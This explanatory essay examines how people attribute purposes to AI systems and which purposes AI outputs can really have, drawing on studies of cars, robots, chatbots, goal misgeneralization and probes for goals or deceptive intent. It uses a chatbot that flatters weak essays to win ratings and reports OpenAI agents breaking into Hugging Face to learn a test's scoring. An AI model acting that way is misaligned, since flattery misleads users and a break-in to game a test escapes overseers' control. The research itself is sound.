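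Little is lost by leaving purposes out of a first lesson, and the pilosa book shows that children can learn without them. Older students need to know what shorthand like "in order to hide" stands for. NARST's *Students' knowledge and awareness of intuitions support scientific understanding of evolution*, which summarizes a 2024 study, likewise recommends teaching students to manage their intuitions instead of trying to erase them. To find out what a student means by the phrase, a teacher can ask what happened to the brown bears. A student who understands selection will say that they caught fewer seals and left fewer cubs, while one who thinks bears changed because they needed to will probably say that they turned white.

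## Do people explain what AI systems do by purposes?

When a self-driving car slows down at a crossing, one person might say that its sensors detected pedestrians, and another that it slowed down to let them cross. The second answer names a purpose, but we can't call it a mistake without knowing how the car works. Researchers have mostly studied which kind of answer people give or prefer, and rarely whether the answer is true.

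### Fourteen traffic scenes

For *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025), Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, each with one blue car. In one, the car turns right past a building that blocks its view and then stops for pedestrians. In another, it passes a row of parked cars and brakes hard when a ball rolls into the road.

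Fifty-four Americans each watched seven of the animations. For each one, they described what the blue car did, explained why it chose those actions to reach its goal, explained how the scene influenced it, and described changes to the scene that would make it act differently. The researchers then recruited 382 other Americans to rate all the answers except the plain descriptions, and excluded 26 raters for failing attention checks. Each person rated 13 answers about one scene on how much they dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions, and on how satisfying, complete and detailed they were. The researchers averaged the last three ratings into a quality score.

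We can't tell from the study what share of people's explanations cite a purpose, because the researchers told the writers which kind of explanation to write. The nearest figure comes from the plain descriptions. Gyevnar and colleagues searched these for phrases such as "in order to" and "to let", and found them in 138 of 361 descriptions (38%). They take this as a sign that people naturally adopt the intentional stance.

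But the most common phrase by far was "wait to", with 78 matches, and it is hard to describe a car stopped at a crossing without saying that it waited for something. The list also included "need to" and "have to", which can express a physical or legal necessity. And the experimenters had told the writers where the car was going, so someone who wrote "to exit" may only have been repeating that.

Raters gave higher quality marks to answers that they thought dealt more with the car's goals. This predicted quality better than how much an answer mentioned other road users, the road layout or traffic laws. However, the same person gave both ratings, and someone who likes an answer may mark it up on every scale. Answers with more of the other features also got higher quality marks, as we would expect if raters did this.

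Comparing answers by the question people were asked gives better evidence, because the researchers controlled the question. Answers to the question about goals scored no higher than answers to the question about influences. Both scored slightly higher than answers to the question about changing the scene, but those were at a disadvantage because the researchers had asked for a change and the raters judged the answers as explanations. One such answer was that the car "could have just kept going maybe hitting the people walking".

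Half of the writers read that the blue car was a "self-driving car", and the other half read only that it was a "car". The two groups' answers focused on goals about equally and received similar marks for quality. So the writers don't seem to have switched to explaining by mechanisms when they knew a computer was driving. But the raters always read that the car was self-driving, so the experiment can't show whether they like explanations by purpose as much for machines as for human drivers.

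### Mental and mechanical descriptions of a robot

Earlier experiments used photographs of a humanoid robot called iCub. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) showed 34 short picture stories about iCub to 106 Italians. Each story had a slider below it, with a mechanical description at one end and a mental one at the other. For example, one end said that iCub "tracked the girl's hand movements" and the other that it "understood that the girl wants the ball".

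The average was 40.73 on a scale from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental), so people leaned somewhat toward the mechanical descriptions. Averages for individual stories ranged from 10 to 78. Of the 89 people who had no experience with robots, 62 leaned toward mechanical descriptions overall and 27 toward mental ones.

These choices are only indirect evidence about purposes. Saying that iCub understood what the girl wanted attributes a mental state to it, but not a purpose. A mechanical description and a purpose could also both be true, for example if a robot tracked a hand in order to pass a ball. *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, which presents a later test of the same kind, acknowledges that mental and mechanical descriptions may not be opposites.

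Older comparisons between robots and people gave mixed results. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* reviews an experiment in which participants attributed intentions to humans more often than to machines. Marchesi and colleagues describe another in which participants explained a robot's behavior in much the same mental terms as a person's, but with less confidence. Marchesi and colleagues also tried to make a human version of their questionnaire, but gave up because explaining a person's movements by the calibration of motors is very strange. Participants who tried that version said the person in the pictures seemed robotic.

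### Choosing a description with a busy mind

If people think of a mental description first and correct it when they can, they should choose mental descriptions more often when they have less attention to spare. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022), in *Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour*, tested something close to this with the iCub stories. While participants dealt with a story about the robot, they also had to remember a simple or complex pattern of black and white squares. This second task was a *cognitive load*, meaning that it took up some of their attention.

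Before adding the load, the researchers had 79 people read one description, look at the story, read the other description, and then keep the first or switch to the second. People took about 0.4 seconds longer to switch from a mental description to a mechanical one than the reverse. Three further experiments, each with about 70 people, varied when participants had to remember the pattern.

| When people had to remember the pattern | Speed of mental choices under the complex pattern | Share of mental choices under the complex pattern |
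|---|---|---|
| While viewing the story and choosing | About 0.2 seconds faster than mechanical ones | No reliable change |
| Only while choosing | No reliable difference | No reliable change |
| Only while viewing the story | About 0.4 seconds faster than mechanical ones | Slightly higher |

With the simple pattern, mental choices were not reliably faster in any of the three. Spatola and colleagues conclude that a mental description is easier to form, and that load matters while people take in what the robot does.

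Load therefore affected the speed of people's choices much more than the choices they made. The rise in mental choices in the last experiment was only just statistically reliable. But in the studies of nature, time pressure changed people's answers. Spatola and colleagues had predicted an effect on speed, and their results support that prediction, but give little support to the idea that busy people explain robots differently from people who can concentrate.

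The response times are also hard to interpret. Participants couldn't answer until the descriptions had been on the screen for three seconds, and many may have decided before then. The experiments also had no plainly false descriptions as controls, so they can't show whether load made people less critical in general.

### Chatbots

More recent experiments have used large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Most measure what people attribute to the model, but few have participants explain a particular output.

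Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, came close to testing whether people explain what AI systems do by purposes. They had 59 Mandarin speakers read exchanges such as one in which somebody says "I ate fried chicken all day today" and gets the reply "You eat so healthily!" Both groups read the same replies, but 30 participants believed that a person had written them and 29 believed that an AI companion had. Afterward, participants said whether each odd reply was ironic, polite, a misunderstanding or something else.

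Each participant judged 40 exchanges. When participants thought a person had written the replies, they called about 70% of them ironic and put about 15% down to misunderstanding. When they thought an AI had written them, they called about 55% ironic and put about 39% down to misunderstanding. A late brain response that often accompanies irony was also weaker in people who thought they were reading an AI's words.

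People were less likely to explain the same words by an intention when they came from an AI, though they still did so more than half the time. But "misunderstanding" is not a mechanical explanation, because a companion that misunderstands a remark may still be trying to answer it. Participants may also have been making a sensible guess about how often chatbots get things wrong. The study was small and not preregistered.

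The way a language model is presented can also affect what people believe about its intentions. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people watched videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video made people more likely to believe the models have intentions, and a further study with 604 people replicated this. People who believe this may well explain a chatbot's answers by what it is trying to achieve, but the belief is not itself such an explanation.

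An experiment with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, has a similar limit. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They rated how far each party could have foreseen the outcome, with an average of 67.9 for the AI and 38.1 for the user. Acting for a purpose usually requires some foresight, but one can foresee a result without aiming at it. The AI had also chosen the method itself, which is a reason for anybody to credit it with more foresight than the user.

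### What experts say

In their review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note that even experts are prone to using intentional language about AI. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) adds that the same person, whether a researcher, policymaker or ordinary user, can hold both informal and technical theories of these systems. This sounds like Kelemen's coexistence account of beliefs about nature.

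But an expert may have chosen the word deliberately. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) advises AI researchers that terms for human intentions can reasonably describe a model if the evidence supports them. To say that a model deceived somebody, for example, researchers should show that it gave false information and that it had an accurate representation of the truth at the time. A researcher who says "deceived" after checking this is reporting a finding, which may be right or wrong, rather than falling back on an intuition.

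No one seems to have published a test of purpose-based explanations of AI under time pressure. No published study seems to compare unwarranted purposes for AI outputs with equally plausible false statements about mechanisms, a comparison also missing from the research on nature. AI researchers have apparently never taken a test like the one Kelemen, Rottman and Seston gave to physical scientists.

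### From rocks to machines

Some researchers connect the two subjects anyway. Freire and colleagues discuss the idea that evolution gave people a "social tool kit" for attributing mental states, and suggest it could explain why children talk about clouds as if they had intentions. They use the same idea to explain how adults treat AI. Spatola and colleagues cite the 2009 experiment with hurried undergraduates as evidence that people attribute more intentions to agents under cognitive load. But those students were judging explanations of things like the sun's heat rather than agents, and they were short of time, not busy with a second task.

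Even if people often explain what AI systems do by purposes, that is little evidence of whether they are promiscuous in Kelemen's sense. If people extend their understanding of intentional action too far, as Kelemen thinks, they should certainly extend it to robots, because a robot reaching for a ball looks much more like somebody acting than a rock does. But people who don't extend it too far would also explain the robot by purposes, because its behavior really does look directed at a goal.

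It is also much harder to tell when such an explanation is wrong for an AI system than for a rock. An AI system has designers, a training history and perhaps goals of its own, and a purpose from any of these might help explain what it does.

As the blue car brakes for a ball, a child comes out from behind a truck. Someone might say that the car braked to avoid hitting a child. This could be true if its software treats a ball as a sign that a child may follow. If the software brakes for any moving object, the car had no such aim, though its engineers may have written the rule with children in mind. The animation would look the same in both cases, so a rater who has seen only the animation can't know which explanation is correct.

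When people explain what an AI system does by a purpose, they may often mean its makers' purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that someone refused credit by a program may reasonably want an explanation in terms of the bank's financial goals, even if the program has none. Rao and colleagues mention that people once rated irony from a much simpler program as about as intentional as human irony, and suggest that those people may have seen the machine as an extension of its programmer. The questionnaires about cars and robots didn't ask people whose purpose they had in mind.

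People may also mean only what an output is for, not why the system produced it. Joo, Yousif and Knobe drew the same distinction with the drinking straws. For example, a person could agree that a chatbot's closing question is for keeping users talking without thinking that this is why the chatbot produced it.

Knowing how a model works doesn't automatically rule out explaining its behavior by beliefs and desires. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, argues that people are often too quick to rule this out based on a description of the model's algorithm. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly argues that learning to predict the next piece of text explains where a model's abilities came from, but that the model may have acquired a real mental capacity in the process. The paper grants that a model's causal history does sometimes compete with the mental explanation.

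Not every explanation by purpose is justified. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, it can be rational to treat a system as an agent when doing so reliably predicts its behavior, but this strategy becomes fragile when the system is unstable. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) holds that some language model behavior is better explained in non-rational terms. If a chatbot gives different answers to the same question, it may have no aim that explains the difference.

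To find out whether people accept *unwarranted* purposes for AI, researchers would need a system whose workings they know. They could build a simple program that labels a photograph "bear" only because it detects snow. "It wrote 'bear' in order to warn hikers" and "it wrote 'bear' because the camera was cold" would then both be false. The same participants should also judge sentences about rocks and rain. The tendency to see purpose in nature overlaps only a little with the tendency to see it in life events, so researchers shouldn't assume that either extends to machines.

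## Which purposes can an AI output really have?

Suppose a student pastes a weak essay into a chatbot and asks for an opinion, and the chatbot replies that the essay is thoughtful and well organized. If someone says the chatbot wrote this "in order to" do something, they could mean any of three purposes.

The company that built the chatbot wanted it to give helpful answers, which is the *designer intent*. During training, people rated the chatbot's answers, and the kinds of answers they rated highly became more common. If they rated praise highly, the *training-selected function* of the praise is to win good ratings. The chatbot might also have the student's approval as a *system goal*, in which case it would write something else if that would please the student more.

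The praise fails by the company's standard, because flattery doesn't help anyone write better, though it may succeed by the standard of the ratings. Neither fact is enough to determine whether the chatbot is pursuing approval.

### How training changes a network

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, explain training with an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which gives people credit scores. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that each do some arithmetic on the numbers they receive and pass on the result. Every connection between units has a *weight*, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training repeats four steps:

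1. The network receives the records of a past customer and produces a score.
2. The program compares this with the score that a human assessor gave the same customer. The difference is the error.
3. It calculates whether a small change to each weight would have made the error larger or smaller.
4. It shifts the weights in the direction that makes the error smaller, and moves on to another customer.

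After a great many rounds, the network's scores come close to the assessors'.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes two kinds of training a chatbot can go through. First the network learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, where the right answer is the word that actually comes next. Then it may go through *reinforcement learning*, in which it gets a score for its own answer but isn't shown a right one. That score can come from human judgments. If raters score a flattering answer slightly higher than a candid one often enough, the network becomes more likely to flatter, even if nobody told it to.

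Butlin argues that this is a consequence etiology, the kind of causal history that Wright's condition requires. Training keeps the combinations of weights that have the right effects and alters the ones that don't. The chatbot's praise would then meet the condition, since praise wins good ratings and the chatbot now praises people because its earlier praise won them. This would hold even if nobody at the company wanted the chatbot to praise people.

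One doubt is that nothing competes, as animals do in natural selection. Training adjusts a single network, and no rival networks die out. Butlin replies that selection acts on a population while learning acts on one system, and that in both, feedback decides which features last. A rat that learns to press a lever for food isn't competing with other rats either, yet its lever-pressing has a purpose by Wright's standard. So training is more like conditioning than like evolution, which is no reason to deny that it produces functions. (Some rivalry may come later, if a company tries out several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that customers like best.)

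Training is also less blind than evolution. Mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, whereas the program in the SmartCredit example calculates which changes to the weights would reduce the error before making them. But the weights still have their final values because of their effect on the error, which is all that Wright's condition requires.

A more serious worry is the leak in Boorse's hose, which also persists because of its effects but has no function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who lists the processes that can give things functions, including learning from feedback, rather than offering one rule that excludes the leak. Butlin adds that learning processes come from natural selection or design, so they have functions too. That is a real difference from the hose, since engineers set up the ratings to improve the chatbot's answers, while nobody intended the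 leak to do anything.

This shows that training can give an output a function, but not that it gave this output this particular function. The text the chatbot first learned from probably includes many kind comments on students' work. If the chatbot praised weak essays just as much before anyone rated its answers, the praise isn't there because raters liked it. Engineers could check this by comparing the network before and after the ratings, or by training a second copy with raters who dislike flattery.

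Even when the ratings did produce the praise, its function can be hard to determine. Cappelen and Dever recount a similar problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about frogs. If all the small, dark, flying things around a frog are flies, evolution can't have favored catching flies over catching small, dark, flying things. Similarly, if the answers that encouraged people were always the ones that flattered them, we can't tell from the ratings whether the raters were rewarding encouragement or flattery.

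### Whose purpose counts?

Cappelen and Dever ask where an AI system's purposes come from because they want to know what gives its internal states their meaning. They list three options and don't choose between them:

- The purposes come from what the designers intended.
- They come from whatever promotes the system's own "survival", or the nearest thing to survival that an AI system has.
- They belong to the people and the AI system together, as a single larger system.

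They compare the survival option to trained wasps. People can train a wasp to find land mines by giving it sugar along with the smell of TNT. The wasp knows nothing about mines and flies toward the smell because doing so has brought it sugar. "It flew there in order to find a mine" therefore describes the trainers' purpose, not the wasp's.

The chatbot may be in the same position as the wasp, but it is much harder to say what it would be seeking. A hungry wasp looks for food in many ways and places, so we have independent reasons to think it wants food. Survival for a chatbot could mean keeping its weights unchanged or staying in service, and a compliment on an essay gives us no reason to think the chatbot is seeking either.

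The other two options bring in human purposes. A conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), defends a version that counts the intentions of a system's designers, its users and the companies that deploy it. On this view, a chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if training only taught it to predict words.

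The abstract extends this to parts of the network that no engineer understands. The philosopher C. Hurshman argued in 2024 that such parts can't get functions from anyone's intentions, because engineers have no beliefs about what the parts do. The abstract's counterexample is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans couldn't have known this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals contribute to that by forming the plates. Likewise, a part of the chatbot could have the function of detecting weak arguments if that is how it contributes to the job people give the chatbot.

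This view explains well why flattery counts as a malfunction in a writing tutor, even if training encouraged it. It is less useful for explaining why the chatbot wrote the praise. Suppose a school adopts the same chatbot to comfort nervous pupils. Like the drinking straws that became wind chimes, its compliments immediately have a new use, even though the chatbot's weights haven't changed.

### From a function to a goal

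A heart has a function, but it isn't trying to do anything. Butlin thinks many AI systems are like hearts in this respect. AlexNet, a program from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its answers don't affect which photograph comes next, so it can't learn to do one thing now for the sake of something later. But a program that learns a video game by reinforcement can learn to make a move that earns no points in order to score higher later.

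Butlin says that systems of this second kind have goals, and that a network trained only to predict the next word has none. A chatbot that has also learned from ratings seems to be of this kind, because each word it writes affects what it can write next and the rating depends on the whole answer.

But Butlin defines a system's goal by its history, as whatever its actions were selected for, namely greater reward. He says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. His "goal" is therefore close to a function of the whole system that was selected by training, and a system could have one while its present behavior aimed at something else.

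Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in an early experiment, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the network became good at reaching it.

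The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its designers had wanted it to get coins, and its habit of running right had survived training because it led to coins. So "It ran right in order to get the coin" correctly explains how the habit arose but misstates the network's goal when it ran past the coin.

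The network might have been heading for the wall rather than simply to the right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The network reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. The network also had a second part, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the learning. The critic had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chose the moves. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was there made no noticeable difference.

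Other games gave similar results. One network learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, in training that did not favor color over shape. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

Langosco and colleagues found that the problem shrank greatly when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which a network trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could handle coins anywhere in a level. So the same reward can produce different behavior, depending on the situations in which the system earns it.

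It is harder to say whether the CoinRun network had a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues suggest calling behavior goal-directed when we can predict it better by assuming the agent pursues some reward than by assuming it follows a fixed rule. They could calculate this only for a small grid, where an efficient path to the target's former location was almost certainly goal-directed, while a path that got stuck had a 7% probability of being goal-directed. Both "its goal was to go right" and "it moved right and jumped over whatever was in the way" are good summaries of what the CoinRun network did.

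The essay example needs a test like the moved coin. In training, the answers that won approval were presumably also warm, polite and full of compliments, so the test would have to separate approval from these traits. For example, the student could mention being furious about empty praise from a previous tutor. A chatbot that pursues approval should then become more critical, while one that compliments out of habit should continue to do so. The student would have to hint at wanting criticism rather than ask for it, since a chatbot that simply follows instructions would also become critical if asked.

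### Testing for goals

Researchers have recently combined tests of behavior with tests of what goes on inside the network. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a grid one step at a time toward a goal square. The model made more mistakes on larger grids with more walls, but did equally well when the researchers rotated or mirrored a grid.

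They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

The model may have been trying to reach the goal square the whole time and mistakenly thought the key would help. The instructions explained what keys and doors were, and a player who sees a key in a puzzle can reasonably expect to need it. An observer might instead conclude that the model wanted the key itself.

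Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small programs meant to read particular information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Some wrong turns may therefore have been reasonable moves on an inaccurate map. Someone who judged the model only by its wrong turns could have wrongly concluded that it lacked the goal.

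Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for goals more directly. They count something as a goal only if it exists before the action begins, allows different means in different circumstances, and lasts while the action is under way. They gave a language model programming tasks with two to four steps, such as checking whether a list contains any palindromes, and identified 122 small components that seemed to carry information about the next step.

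A description they generated from these components matched the next step about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line, and more than 90% of the time at the indent that opens the new line. They also copied the activity at the indent into a run where the model was writing in another programming language. The model then carried out the copied step about 87% of the time, in code that suited that language.

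This is good evidence that something in the network represents what the model is about to do and helps bring it about, so it meets the first two requirements well. The third is more complicated, because this kind of network can't carry one internal state through a long stretch of writing. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it keeps rereading the request, compares it with the work so far, and does what remains. The goal lasts partly because it remains in the user's instructions. We would also expect a person who wanted to finish a job to stick to it despite obstacles, but models of this size didn't reliably do so when the researchers put obstacles in the way.

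The goals in this experiment came from the prompt. A chatbot that praises an essay to win approval would be pursuing a goal nobody had asked for, presumably in many conversations. Sen Sharma and colleagues report that the same components also revealed the intentions of a model with harmful aims, so the method might work for such goals too.

Finding information in a network doesn't show that it affects the network's output. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) describes probes that could tell whether a person sharing some work wanted recognition or an evaluation. The probes worked in all six models tested, but three of the models often failed to act on what the probes detected. A chatbot could likewise register that a student is hoping for praise without this affecting its answer. To show that it did affect the answer, researchers would have to change this internal state and see whether the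 praise changed too.

Probes can also detect the wrong thing. *Position* (2026), a paper that asks for stronger evidence in research on harmful AI motives, describes ways to test probes meant to detect deceptive intent. In these tests, a model says false things without trying to fool anyone, for example by being sarcastic, playing a game in which only wrong answers count, or translating somebody else's lie. A probe that responds to all of these detects falsehood rather than an intention to deceive. A probe for approval-seeking would need similar tests, since it might respond to any friendly language, including a love letter the chatbot is translating.

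### Beliefs and goals together

People usually work out what someone wants by making assumptions about what she believes. If a woman takes an umbrella, we conclude that she wants to stay dry because we assume she thinks it will rain. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals. The chatbot may have thought the essay was good and praised it to give an honest opinion, or thought it was weak and praised it to please the student.

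One could tell the chatbot that a stranger wrote the same essay and ask for a grade. A low mark this time would suggest that it could tell the essay was weak. But the paper warns that when a model contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement reflects what it believes. Perhaps the chatbot is just harsher on strangers' work. Systems that take actions give better evidence, because an action can conflict with what the system says.

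*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that there is no objective measure of whether a system has goals. Tests of behavior depend on what the tester means by a goal, and probes depend on how the tester interprets the internal states. On this view, a positive result shows only that a particular model of goal-seeking fits the system well. This is a fair warning about single measurements, but some descriptions still fit better than others. For example, "it was heading for the wall" was a reasonable description of the CoinRun network's moves until the network ran through the wall 114 times.

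### Two ways to be wrong

People can see a goal that isn't there. Freire and colleagues call one form of this *linguistic pareidolia*, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. People normally use language to express thoughts and wishes, so fluent writing seems to come from a mind that has them. If the chatbot's praise is only a habit left over from training, a company that looks for a hidden desire to be liked may overlook the raters who keep rating compliments highly.

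An observer can also wrongly deny that a system has a goal, perhaps on the grounds that engineers built it or that it works by arithmetic. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with goals its makers didn't intend might behave well when doing so served those goals. A company that had dismissed the possibility of such goals might see the flattery stop during testing and assume it had solved the problem.

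Freire and colleagues accept that some attributions of this kind are correct. They suggest the term *agentic tool* for a system that pursues goals with some independence but whose objectives remain grounded in human design and use. The term suits the model that wrote programs to order better than it suits the CoinRun network, because nobody wanted the network to run past the coin.

Investigators faced these problems after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) infers the agents' motives from about 1,300 records of actions and written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. It concludes only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning how a test was scored. The investigation's scope did not include how training had produced the behavior.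 According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to ask both what motives drove the behavior and how training and deployment produced those motives.

The same goes for the much smaller matter of the essay. Before saying that the chatbot praised it in order to win approval, an observer should be able to answer several questions:

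- Whose purpose is this? The company may want approval for the sake of sales, even if the chatbot isn't pursuing it.
- Did winning approval help to produce the praise, or would the chatbot have written the same thing if nobody had ever rated its answers?
- Which other purposes would have led to the same words, and in what situation would they lead to different ones?
- Could the chatbot tell that the essay was weak, and that the student was hoping for praise?
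- If researchers changed whatever inside the network seems to stand for approval, would the answer change?
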